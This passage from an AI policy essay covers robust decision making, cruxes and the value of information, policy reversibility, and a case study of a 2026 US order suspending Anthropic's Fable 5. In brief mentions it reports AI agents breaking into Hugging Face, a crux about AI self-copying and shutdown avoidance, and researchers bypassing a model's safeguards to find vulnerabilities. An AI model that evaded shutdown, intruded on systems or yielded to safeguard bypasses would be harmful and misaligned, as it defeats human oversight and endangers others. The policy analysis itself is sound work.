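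That answers the complaint about uncertain numbers, but not the one about missing causes. If a model of AI licensing leaves out the possibility that developers move abroad, running it more times won't reveal that possibility. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) addresses this problem for climate policy by comparing policies across several model structures as well as different inputs. AI researchers have fewer models to compare. There is also little evidence that the method improves long-run results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it is too new for anyone to have observed the long-run effects of policies recommended using it.

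Philosophers have raised a deeper problem, that robustness may implicitly bring probabilities back in. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that counting the futures in which a policy succeeds looks very much like treating all of them as equally likely. In the invented table, if the highest acceptable loss is 20, testing succeeds in two futures and the licence in one. But if an analyst splits "fast, sound tests" into three futures, one each for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with the same losses in each, the licence succeeds in three of six futures and testing in two. The recommendation then switches from testing to the licence, even though only the way the futures are divided has changed.

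Mogensen and Thorstad think the problem may have an answer. One partial remedy is to stop counting and show which beliefs would support each policy, as the formula with *p* and *q* does. Readers can then see the probabilities and substitute their own. This is close to ordinary expected-loss analysis, which raises the question of why a new method is needed. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* argues that a good decision may well be the one with the best expected result, but that institutions often can't calculate it. Robust Decision Making also covers how to find options, build models and decide when to stop, whereas expected loss is only a rule for the final choice. That seems right, and it makes robustness a practical method for people with limited knowledge rather than a rival theory of what makes a decision good.

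The last complaint, that robust advice is bland, is only partly right. Much of what RAND recommends on any timeline, such as expertise, monitoring and international forums, is hard to oppose, and a minister might reasonably ask what the analysis added. But the method doesn't always lead to the mildest option. In the climate study, choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret meant faster cuts in emissions, and in the invented table, the worst-loss rule selects the strictest option available. Bland advice usually comes from leaving burdensome options off the list, or from dropping any policy that somebody in the room dislikes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States give priority to avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keeping later options open, rather than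 trying to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it. A government that followed this moderate-sounding advice would have to stop treating victory in the race as its main goal, which plenty of people in Washington would oppose.

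## Finding the questions on which a recommendation turns

A crux is a question whose answer would change the recommendation. In the invented example, the quality of the tests isn't a crux for legislators who put the chance of fast progress between 14 and 56 percent. They can all vote for testing whether or not they trust the tests, though they may still argue about the tests for months.

The quality of the tests is disputed and important, but if the chance of fast progress is 30 percent, testing is the best option whether the tests are sound or poor. The expected loss under the testing rule is 12.5 with sound tests and 24.5 with poor ones, compared with 30 in both cases with no rule and 27 or 36 with a licence. A minister who asks "what would I do differently if I knew?" may find that some of the fiercest arguments among experts don't affect the decision.

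Other cruxes are rarely debated. One is how much testing costs developers, which was the crux for the two advisers who both put the chance of fast progress at 15 percent.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before deciding. If *L*(*a*) is the loss from option *a*, and *x* is the answer to some question, then

value of information = min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*)] − E( min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*) | *x*] ).

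The first term is the expected loss from the option that looks best today. The second is the expected loss if the legislature learns the answer and then picks the best option given that answer, averaged over the possible answers. If the same option is best whatever the answer, the two terms are equal and learning the answer has no value for this decision.

Suppose the chance of fast progress is 30 percent and the tests are equally likely to be sound or poor. Testing is the best option today, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 5 = 18.5. If the legislature could learn the speed of progress before choosing, it would pass no rule in a slow future, for a loss of 0, and require a licence in a fast one, for an average loss of 35. Its expected loss would be 0.3 × 35 = 10.5, so learning the speed is worth 8. Learning whether the tests are sound is worth 0, because the legislature would choose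 testing either way.

At a 60 percent chance of fast progress, testing is only slightly better than the licence, with an expected loss of 32 against 33. If the legislature learned that the tests were sound, it would keep testing, with a loss of 20. If it learned that they were poor, it would switch to the licence, with a loss of 42 instead of 44. The average of 20 and 42 is 31, so learning the quality of the tests now reduces the expected loss by 1. That quality has become a crux, although only the estimated chance of fast progress has changed.

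| What the legislature learns before voting (invented figures) | Value if the chance of fast progress is 30% | Value if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of progress, for certain | 8 | 11 |
| A reading of the speed that is right 90% of the time | 4 | 7 |
| A reading of the speed that is right 80% of the time | 0.1 | 5 |
| Whether the tests are sound, for certain | 0 | 1 |

The two middle rows are more realistic than the first, since nobody can tell a legislature with certainty how fast AI will progress. For a legislature that starts at a 30 percent chance of fast progress, a reading that is right 80 percent of the time is nearly worthless. A "fast" reading raises the chance to about 63 percent, barely past the 62.5 percent at which the licence becomes the better option. A "slow" reading lowers it to just under 10 percent, where testing is still slightly better than no rule. A legislature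 that starts at 60 percent is already close to switching to the licence, so the same reading is worth much more to it.

These values also limit how much money or delay research is worth. They depend on the loss figures, which include value judgements, so two ministers who agree on all the odds may still have different cruxes.

### Looking for cruxes about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes in the dispute over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 22 participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven specialists who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks in the spring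 of 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

Participants debated online and in moderated video calls, and they and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

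The two groups barely moved towards each other. The median sceptic went from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the median worried participant from 25 percent to 20 percent. Some of that fall had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

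The crux expected to reduce the groups' disagreement most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would change their views. Years without such a finding would reassure the worried group.

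Otherwise the two groups mostly cared about different questions. The sceptics' top questions included whether anyone would develop technology capable of causing human extinction and whether AI would heavily influence a democratic election. The worried group gave more weight to whether respected alignment researchers would change their minds and whether major powers would go to war. Several popular topics of public debate were weak cruxes for both groups, including whether economic growth would be faster by 2030 and whether governments would require testing before release.

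The cruxes explained so little partly because of arithmetic. Someone's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1 percent therefore can't think there is more than a one-in-ten chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1 percent, because that possibility alone would put today's figure above 0.1 percent.

A perfect crux is possible in principle. The institute imagines Alice, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent, and Bob, who puts it at 40 percent. Both think a catastrophe is very likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether it will, so they will agree about the risk by 2030. The real participants had no such crux. They disagreed about events long after 2030, and the two sides' median dates for when AI would displace humans as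 the main force shaping the future were 2045 and 2450.

The institute also uses "value of information" to mean how much an answer would change somebody's beliefs, whereas the formula above measures how much it would improve a decision. One sceptic thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, since both were "too damn high". For that participant, most of the gap the project was studying made no difference to policy. Conversely, a legislature that raises its estimate of the chance of fast progress from 8 percent to 10 percent has hardly changed its beliefs, but in the invented table it should now require testing.

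### Better questions from interviews

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than those already popular on forecasting platforms. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and which plausible earlier events would shift that estimate. They used the interviews to write 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their view of the risk.

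The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from two platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions.

The comparison favoured the interview questions, because nobody had picked the ten platform questions for what they reveal about extinction. People on forecasting platforms choose questions because the events interest them. Only eight people rated the questions, and they were relatively sceptical about the risk. The interview questions scored nine times higher, but their scores were still low. On a scale where 100 percent is the information from learning for certain whether AI causes extinction, the best platform question scored 0.28 percent and the best interview question 6.34 percent.

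The top question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths to which society failed to respond effectively. The answer would be very informative, but it would come far too late for a government that waited for it. The second-ranked question, at 3.55 percent, is more useful as a warning because it covers lesser harms by 2030. It resolves positively if, for example, AI systems keep at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

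The method took more than 20 interviews and a lot of drafting, and few ministries could do that for every bill. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions. An adviser could also ask experts which events would change their recommendation, rather than their estimate of the probability of extinction, and would probably get a more useful list.

### The disagreements behind AGI timelines

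Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes that lead experts to different forecasts of AGI.

| Crux | The question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will more computing power and data be enough for AGI with existing methods, or does it need new ones? | Whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle new kinds of problem |
| Diffusion | Once AGI exists, how quickly will it transform the economy and society? | Hard to get in advance; perhaps how much more capable systems cope with obstacles to adoption |
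| Takeoff | Once AI matches people at key tasks, how quickly will it improve further, and will anyone see this in time to respond? | How much of AI research AI is doing, and whether that makes research faster |

A question can be a crux for a forecast without affecting which policy to recommend. The speed of diffusion matters a great deal to a labour ministry, because slow adoption gives it time to retrain people. It matters much less to officials who worry about biological weapons, since an attacker needs only one capable model and can use it long before the economy has changed. The speed of takeoff is a crux for any rule that relies on warnings. A disclosure law can work if society has years to react to what developers disclose, but it will do little if the important changes happen within weeks.

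There has been some progress on the capability crux. Some sceptics argue that current methods can't produce the creative leaps needed to invent better methods. The AI-made solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 counts against that, though an AI could be brilliant at mathematics and still bad at designing AI systems.

Evidence on diffusion is harder to interpret. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which suggests rapid adoption, but a study of Danish workers found almost no effect on the labour market by early 2024. Sarma and colleagues point out that a transformative technology would also look like this in its early years; electricity, for example, took decades to raise measured productivity. Both sides can therefore accept the same statistics without changing their minds.

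There is little public data on the takeoff crux. Developers have the best records of how much research AI does for them, but they also have reasons to emphasise its contribution. Staff impressions are a poor substitute for data. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20 percent faster when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people are probably no better at judging their own speed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. Benchmarks also don't show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, which is arguably what a regulator most needs to know.

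### Assumptions inside proposals

An adviser can also look for cruxes in the policy proposals themselves. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, set out a method for doing this at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. (The lead author is Mina Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan who writes with Kapoor.) They break each proposal into why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. Then they ask what would have to be true for the parts to work together:

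1. Which risks matter, and who should have the main responsibility for oversight?
2. Do the people who are given tasks exist, and can they do them?
3. Would the proposed tools achieve the proposal's aims?

The CSET team applied these questions to five American proposals: OpenAI's account of its own approach to risk, a plan from three civil society groups, an academic paper, a California bill that the governor vetoed, and a framework from members of Congress. All five assume that disclosures from developers are useful. Four assume that the government has enough technical talent for tasks such as setting standards, and four assume that outside auditors have the capacity and access to examine AI systems. The proposals agree much less about which techniques reduce risk. Only the California bill assumes that developers can completely shut down a model.

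The shared assumptions are good places to look for cruxes. Researchers have already found serious obstacles to independent auditing, including poorly written standards and auditors who are not independent. If there aren't enough competent auditors, four of the five proposals would be hard to carry out, as would a testing rule that relies on outside testers. A legislature could count the qualified auditors within a few months, much sooner than it will learn whether existing methods lead to AGI.

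The method also shows when proposals agree less than they seem to. The academic paper and the Californian bill both aim to prevent catastrophe, but only the paper calls for licences. A minister who sorted proposals by how worried their authors were would miss that difference.

Comparing proposals by their assumptions has limits. A proposal that doesn't mention an assumption may reject it, take it for granted or never have considered it, and Mina Narayanan and colleagues warn against treating silence as disagreement. They also leave out the question of when to act, because the proposals rarely discussed it. That is a serious gap for frontier AI, where much of the argument is about timing. An assumption can also appear in every proposal and still be false, so counting the proposals that share it only shows how much would go wrong if it were false.

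### Agreement on policy without agreement on the future

The authors of *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" disagree about almost everything beyond the next few years. The first group expects AI to transform the world radically, probably within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change of the kind that followed electricity. In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the researcher Nicholas Carlini organised and first drafted. They agreed on these policies:

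- Invest in alignment research, but also develop controls that would work if alignment failed.
- Do not let current AI systems control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres, on their own.
- Require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test models during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- Build up technical expertise in government so that it can track the industry.
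- Generally welcome the spread of AI through the economy, without forcing it into everything.
- Watch for rapid gains in capability that a company keeps secret.

A legislature considering a disclosure bill doesn't have to decide whether superintelligence is coming soon. That may be the biggest question in AI policy, but it isn't a crux for the bill, because people with opposite answers support the same measures. It probably is a crux for licences, limits on open-weight models and a pause in development, none of which the statement mentions.

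The agreement is also general. Both sides want audits, but neither says what should happen to a model that fails one, which a bill would have to specify. The people who agree are a handful of researchers who already wanted to find common ground, and none of them would have to comply with the rules. Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor say in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that common ground on policy is more important than agreement in beliefs, and that even the easy measures will be very hard to put into practice.

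The two sides also found that their short-term forecasts overlapped. Three of them spent two days at a CSET workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They all thought that strong AGI, meaning AI that could do virtually everything the best people can, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks doubtful after the year's results in mathematics, but both sides made it, so its failure would not be evidence for either. Events in the next few years can't do much to decide between theories that make the same predictions about those years.

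### When the answer comes too late

Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before any of the three cruxes is resolved. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions also don't resolve until 2030.

The invented table can be used to estimate how quickly delay reduces the value of an answer. Suppose the chance of fast progress is 30 percent, and the legislature passes nothing until it knows the speed. If progress is slow, it loses nothing by waiting. If progress is fast, it will require a licence, but dangerous models will have done some extra damage *D* in the meantime. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.3 × (35 + *D*), compared with 18.5 from requiring testing at once. Waiting is better only if *D* is below about 27, roughly a quarter of the loss from fast progress with no rule at all.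 Someone who thinks the answer will take five years should doubt that the damage would stay that low.

An adviser should prefer questions that someone can answer before the vote, such as what testing costs or how many competent auditors exist, even if these questions are less profound.

### When the answer changes nobody's mind

Some disagreements persist no matter how much evidence comes in, because each side can explain it away. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on discussions at CSET's July 2025 workshop about whether AI will automate AI research. Suppose a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress see a lack of general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress see poor software that somebody will soon fix. If AI takes over many research tasks, people who expect fast progress see a trend that will continue. Those who expect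 slow progress say those were the easy tasks and progress will stall at the hard ones.

Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute, but they still want companies and governments to collect more of it. Collecting it seems right, because it can inform people outside the two camps. Most legislators have no theory of AI progress to defend. A minister who gives one camp's view a 30 percent chance of being right can reasonably move to 50 percent on evidence that changes neither camp's view.

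The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar difference in outlook among its participants. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived. It was also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps. No finding about a particular AI model directly tests either starting point.

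The two sides may disagree about what the cruxes are. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a crux. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't, because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the technology. They also say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, since they predict slow effects on society, not slow progress in capabilities. The logic is sound, but it means that anyone testing their view should look at how fast companies and governments adopt AI. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

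People may also fail to change their minds about a question they had agreed would matter. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way, found that about 34 percent reported some change in belief, 24 percent reported none and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some in the last group rejected the question, but others described progress, such as learning when each side's theory applies.

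Resolved questions may also fail to favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament and found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, so the early results don't show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. That could be sensible, since respected colleagues may have noticed something new, but it could also mean that everyone is waiting for others to change their minds first.

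Advisers can reduce the problem by asking each side, before anyone knows the answer, which policy it would recommend for each possible result. The sceptics in the 2023 study said that real demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour would shift their views, and three years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Asking the same 22 people what they now think would be easy, and asking whether they would vote differently on a testing bill would be even more useful.

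## Keeping a policy reversible

A legislature may have to vote before anyone can answer the questions its decision depends on. It can still choose a rule that it can change quickly and cheaply once they are answered. The less time and money it takes to undo a choice, the more reversible it is.

Undoing a rule often leaves its effects in place. If a parliament repeals a licensing law, small developers that closed because of it won't immediately reopen. A government that allows open-weight models can ban them later, but developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Sometimes the effects are easier to undo than the rule. A fee fixed by treaty may take ten years to renegotiate, though a government could refund every payment within months. An adviser who calls a policy reversible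 should therefore say whether that means the rule, its effects or both.

### Option value

Option value is the expected gain from being able to change course after learning more. The idea comes partly from economists who studied whether to build on wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a planner who can develop a natural area now or leave it alone, and who will later know more about its value. Because development can't be undone, only leaving the area alone lets the planner use that later knowledge to decide. A planner who compares only the average benefits misses this advantage. Arrow and Fisher showed that development should therefore have to meet a higher standard, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. Henry (1974) similarly showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that planners who replace every uncertain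 quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty*. In their example, a factory costs $1,600 to build, costs nothing to run and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 this year. From next year the price will be either $300 or $100 for good, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected sales are worth $2,200 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $600. A firm that waits a year can build only if the price goes up. Its expected profit in today's money is then

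½ × (3,000 − 1,600/1.1) ≈ 773.

Building now is profitable, but waiting is worth $173 more because the investment is irreversible. If the firm could sell the factory next year for the full $1,600, building now would bring an expected profit of about $827, and there would be no point in waiting.

### Voting twice

The invented example can include a second vote. Suppose half the losses in the table fall in each of two years. The chance of fast progress is 30 percent, the tests are equally likely to be sound or poor, and everyone learns the speed of progress at the end of the first year.

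A fixed testing rule has an expected loss of 18.5 over the two years, as before. If the legislature can revise the rule, the expected loss in the first year is still half of that, or 9.25. In the second year, the legislature requires a licence if progress is fast, for a loss of 17.5, and repeals the rule if progress is slow, for a loss of 0. Fast progress has a probability of 0.3, so the second year adds 0.3 × 17.5 = 5.25, and the total is 14.5.

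| Choice in the first year (invented figures) | Expected loss if fixed | Expected loss if revisable | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 30 | 20.25 | 9.75 |
| Testing and disclosure | 18.5 | 14.5 | 4 |
| Licence before release | 31.5 | 21 | 10.5 |

Being able to revise the policy is worth more than twice as much for the licence as for testing, because an unneeded licence is a much worse mistake than unneeded testing. The licence's entire gain comes from being able to repeal it. Having no rule gains almost as much, but only because the legislature can add one later. Testing gains 4 points, 2.25 from being able to tighten the rule and 1.75 from being able to drop it.

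In the table, a revisable licence has an expected loss of 21, which is worse than even a fixed testing rule, so the legislature's power to repeal a licence is not a good enough reason to start with one. Revision limits how long a mistake lasts, but it doesn't undo the first year's losses.

Making a strict rule revisable lowers the evidence needed to justify it, but only when the alternative is harder to revise. If a licence and a testing rule are both fixed, the threshold for choosing the licence is still a 62.5 percent chance of fast progress. If only the licence can be revised, the threshold falls to 40 percent. If both can be revised, it returns to 62.5 percent, because the second year is the same whichever rule came first. An advocate who says "we can always repeal it" should therefore explain why the milder rule would be harder to change.

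The example also assumes that the legislature learns the same amount whatever it does. In practice, a disclosure rule produces information about models, while a licence that keeps models off the market makes it harder to see how they would have behaved there. With no rule, the legislature may learn a lot about the danger, but only from harm that it allowed to happen.

### Irreversible harm from acting and from waiting

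Arrow and Fisher's planner had one irreversible choice, and waiting was safe. Pindyck (2000) pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that environmental rules usually involve two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution may do permanent damage if a government waits, while acting makes companies spend unrecoverable money on equipment. In frontier AI policy, too, both waiting and acting can have irreversible consequences.

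The clearest irreversible results of waiting are published model weights and harm that has already happened. A later law can't recall the weights or bring back people who died in an attack. Hospitals and banks may also come to rely on a model while a government waits, and restricting it then does damage that an earlier restriction would have avoided. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, warns that early choices about both technology and rules can create lasting path dependencies, shaping what is practical later. It uses the early internet as an example.

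Acting early also has effects that repeal doesn't undo. A new agency has staff, a budget and allies who will defend it after its purpose has gone. Unlike large developers, small ones often can't afford a licensing department, so a licensing requirement may leave fewer competitors even after its repeal. The surviving companies may also lobby against repeal. If a policy delays a medical treatment, repealing it later doesn't help the patients who needed the treatment sooner.

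The example can include both kinds of damage. Suppose that half of the licence's second-year loss in a slow future remains after repeal, because firms have closed for good. The revisable licence then has an expected loss of 26.25 instead of 21. Suppose instead that the legislature starts with no rule and, in a fast future, somebody publishes a dangerous model that no later law can recall. The second-year loss in that future stays at 50 whatever the legislature does, so the freedom to pass a law later is worth nothing and the total expected loss goes back up to 30.

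Option value therefore gives no general answer to whether governments should act early. It is a better guide to particular choices where one option is much easier to undo than the other. A developer that has held back a model's weights for three months can still publish them in a day, but it can never take them back afterward. This supports a short delay when the danger is unclear. The argument weakens if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, because the delay would then protect nobody. When the US government's advisers recommended in 2024 that it monitor open-weight models before restricting any, they kept the law easy to change, but any weights released in the meantime could not be recalled.

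### Four ways to make a law changeable

Legislatures have several tools for this, and they differ most in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Tool | If nobody acts | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The law ends | The legislature, by renewing it |
| Scheduled review | The law stays as it is | The legislature, after reading the review |
| Delegated power to update | The law stays as it is | Officials, within limits set by the law |
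| Postponement | The duties begin on the original date | The legislature, before that date |

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the two-year example, a testing rule that ends after a year without renewal has an expected loss of 24.25, compared with 18.5 for a permanent one, because it leaves no rule in the second year if progress is fast. If the rule always lapses when progress is slow, the sunset clause helps only if the legislature would renew the rule in at least 77 percent of the cases where progress is fast. A licence that ends after a year without renewal has an expected loss of 30.75, slightly better than the 31.5 for a permanent licence. Sunset clauses therefore suit strict rules much better than light ones, at least on these invented figures.

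It is hard to say how often sunset clauses end laws, because most of the evidence comes from well-known cases. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004. About three dozen states, starting with Colorado in 1976, set closing dates for government agencies. Texas has abolished dozens of agencies this way since 1977 but has kept most of those it reviewed. Several states gave up the process.

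Evidence didn't clearly decide either federal case. The assault weapons ban expired because its supporters lacked the votes to renew it, and researchers were still unsure what it had achieved. A sunset clause means legislators must renew a law to keep it, but it can't make them base that decision on what they have learned. It also gives opponents of a useful rule a regular chance to end it by doing nothing.

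Scheduled reviews are safer for a light rule because the rule stays in force if legislators do nothing. California's SB 53, which has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, includes such a review. By the start of 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it can't change them itself. Bommasani and Singer's group had asked for ways to adapt thresholds over time, including by replacing the measure a threshold uses, and a recommendation is a fairly weak version of that. The first review is only now falling due, so there is no record yet of whether legislators act on the advice.

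Rules can be changed faster when lawmakers delegate the power to amend them. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can amend the Act's compute threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states can block the change. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger for regulating frontier models, whether a published number or a classified test, needs an authority that can update the criteria as the technology changes. But officials can also loosen a rule quietly, and companies can lobby them with little public attention. Requiring officials to publish their reasons for each change would help.

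The EU has also postponed parts of its AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, the amendment was the first formal change to the Act since its adoption in 2024. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the delay was meant to allow technical standards and support to be in place before enforcement begins. The duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form was also postponed, and it began on 2 December 2026.

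Postponing a duty is less disruptive than repealing it later, because nobody has yet built a compliance department around its enforcement. But companies that prepared on time spent money sooner than they needed to, while those that held off in the hope of a delay benefited, so more companies may hold off next time. People whom a faulty system treats unfairly will also wait 16 months longer for the protection.

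When legislators reopen a law to change one part, they can change other parts too. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment moved deadlines, but also added prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that one of the new bans covers apps that create fake nude images of people. A government that writes a revision date into a law should expect some changes it did not plan.

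All these tools work only if someone is ready to carry out the revised rule. A legislature that wants to switch from testing to a licence needs people who can judge applications, and training them may take longer than passing the law. Without them, the revisable testing rule in the example loses the 2.25 points that came from tightening it. Mina Narayanan and colleagues make a related argument for investing in whatever several proposals depend on, such as technical staff in government. This makes progress now without committing the government to any one proposal.

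### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US government reversed a restriction on frontier AI after 18 days. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cybersecurity. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that day that it was cutting off every customer to make sure it complied (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

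Commerce acted after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of the flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor problems that other public models could find. It later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but its evidence is specific enough for others to check, and the government has published nothing comparable.

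Officials could stop the model within hours only because the release was reversible. Anthropic had kept the weights on its own servers, and customers reached the model over the internet. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have achieved very little. Even so, the order couldn't undo everything from those three days. Users kept what the model had written for them, and anyone who had collected its answers to train another model still had them.

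An emergency stop based on disputed evidence can be defended for its option value. If officials really feared a cyber weapon, a short halt gave them time to investigate, and they could lift it when they knew more. The argument depends on how much of the halt's effect they could undo.

### What came back and what did not

The legal restriction ended completely, and ordinary customers around the world got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks. Much of the expected financial damage also disappeared. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimated Anthropic's market value 90 days after a share listing. In the pessimistic case, the estimate fell from $750 billion before the order to $627 billion during it, then rose to about $720 billion, recovering roughly three-quarters of the fall. These are one forecaster's estimates, so they show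 the order's effect on expectations, not the sales lost. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected while the order was in force.

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Mythos 5 returned at first only for a set of US organisations. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research. Some of this may be good policy, and the company says it builds on nearly two years of earlier cooperation. But Anthropic agreed to these terms while its main product was off the market or had just returned, and the terms remained after the order ended.

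In his letter ending the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also reserved the right to impose them again "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter, quoted in the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), set no criteria for doing so and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Other developers took note. On 26 June, while the order was still in force, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, despite an executive order of 2 June that disclaimed any licensing requirement. The centre is an advocacy group and a critic of the administration, though it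 accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its description seems broadly right. A company that has watched the government switch off a competitor's product will find it hard to treat the next request as optional. The administration reportedly finished a written framework in August but had still not published it by mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. (Conner also wrote the centre's article.)

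Confidence abroad did not fully return either. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune that "almost nobody" had taken seriously the idea that the United States could cut off access. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) reports his comment and a warning that European companies had no ready alternative. *Dependence Day?* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026), published three days after the order, used it to argue for European digital autonomy. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) describes how companies in Tokyo and Beijing launched alternative models while the order was in force.

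The order probably sped up changes that were already under way. Nobody builds a frontier model in two weeks, so the Asian companies must have been working on theirs already, and European politicians had worried about American technology for years. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* finds that trust between European and American security specialists stayed strong. But a customer who now pays for a second supplier still has that expense after 1 July.

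### Easy for whom to reverse?

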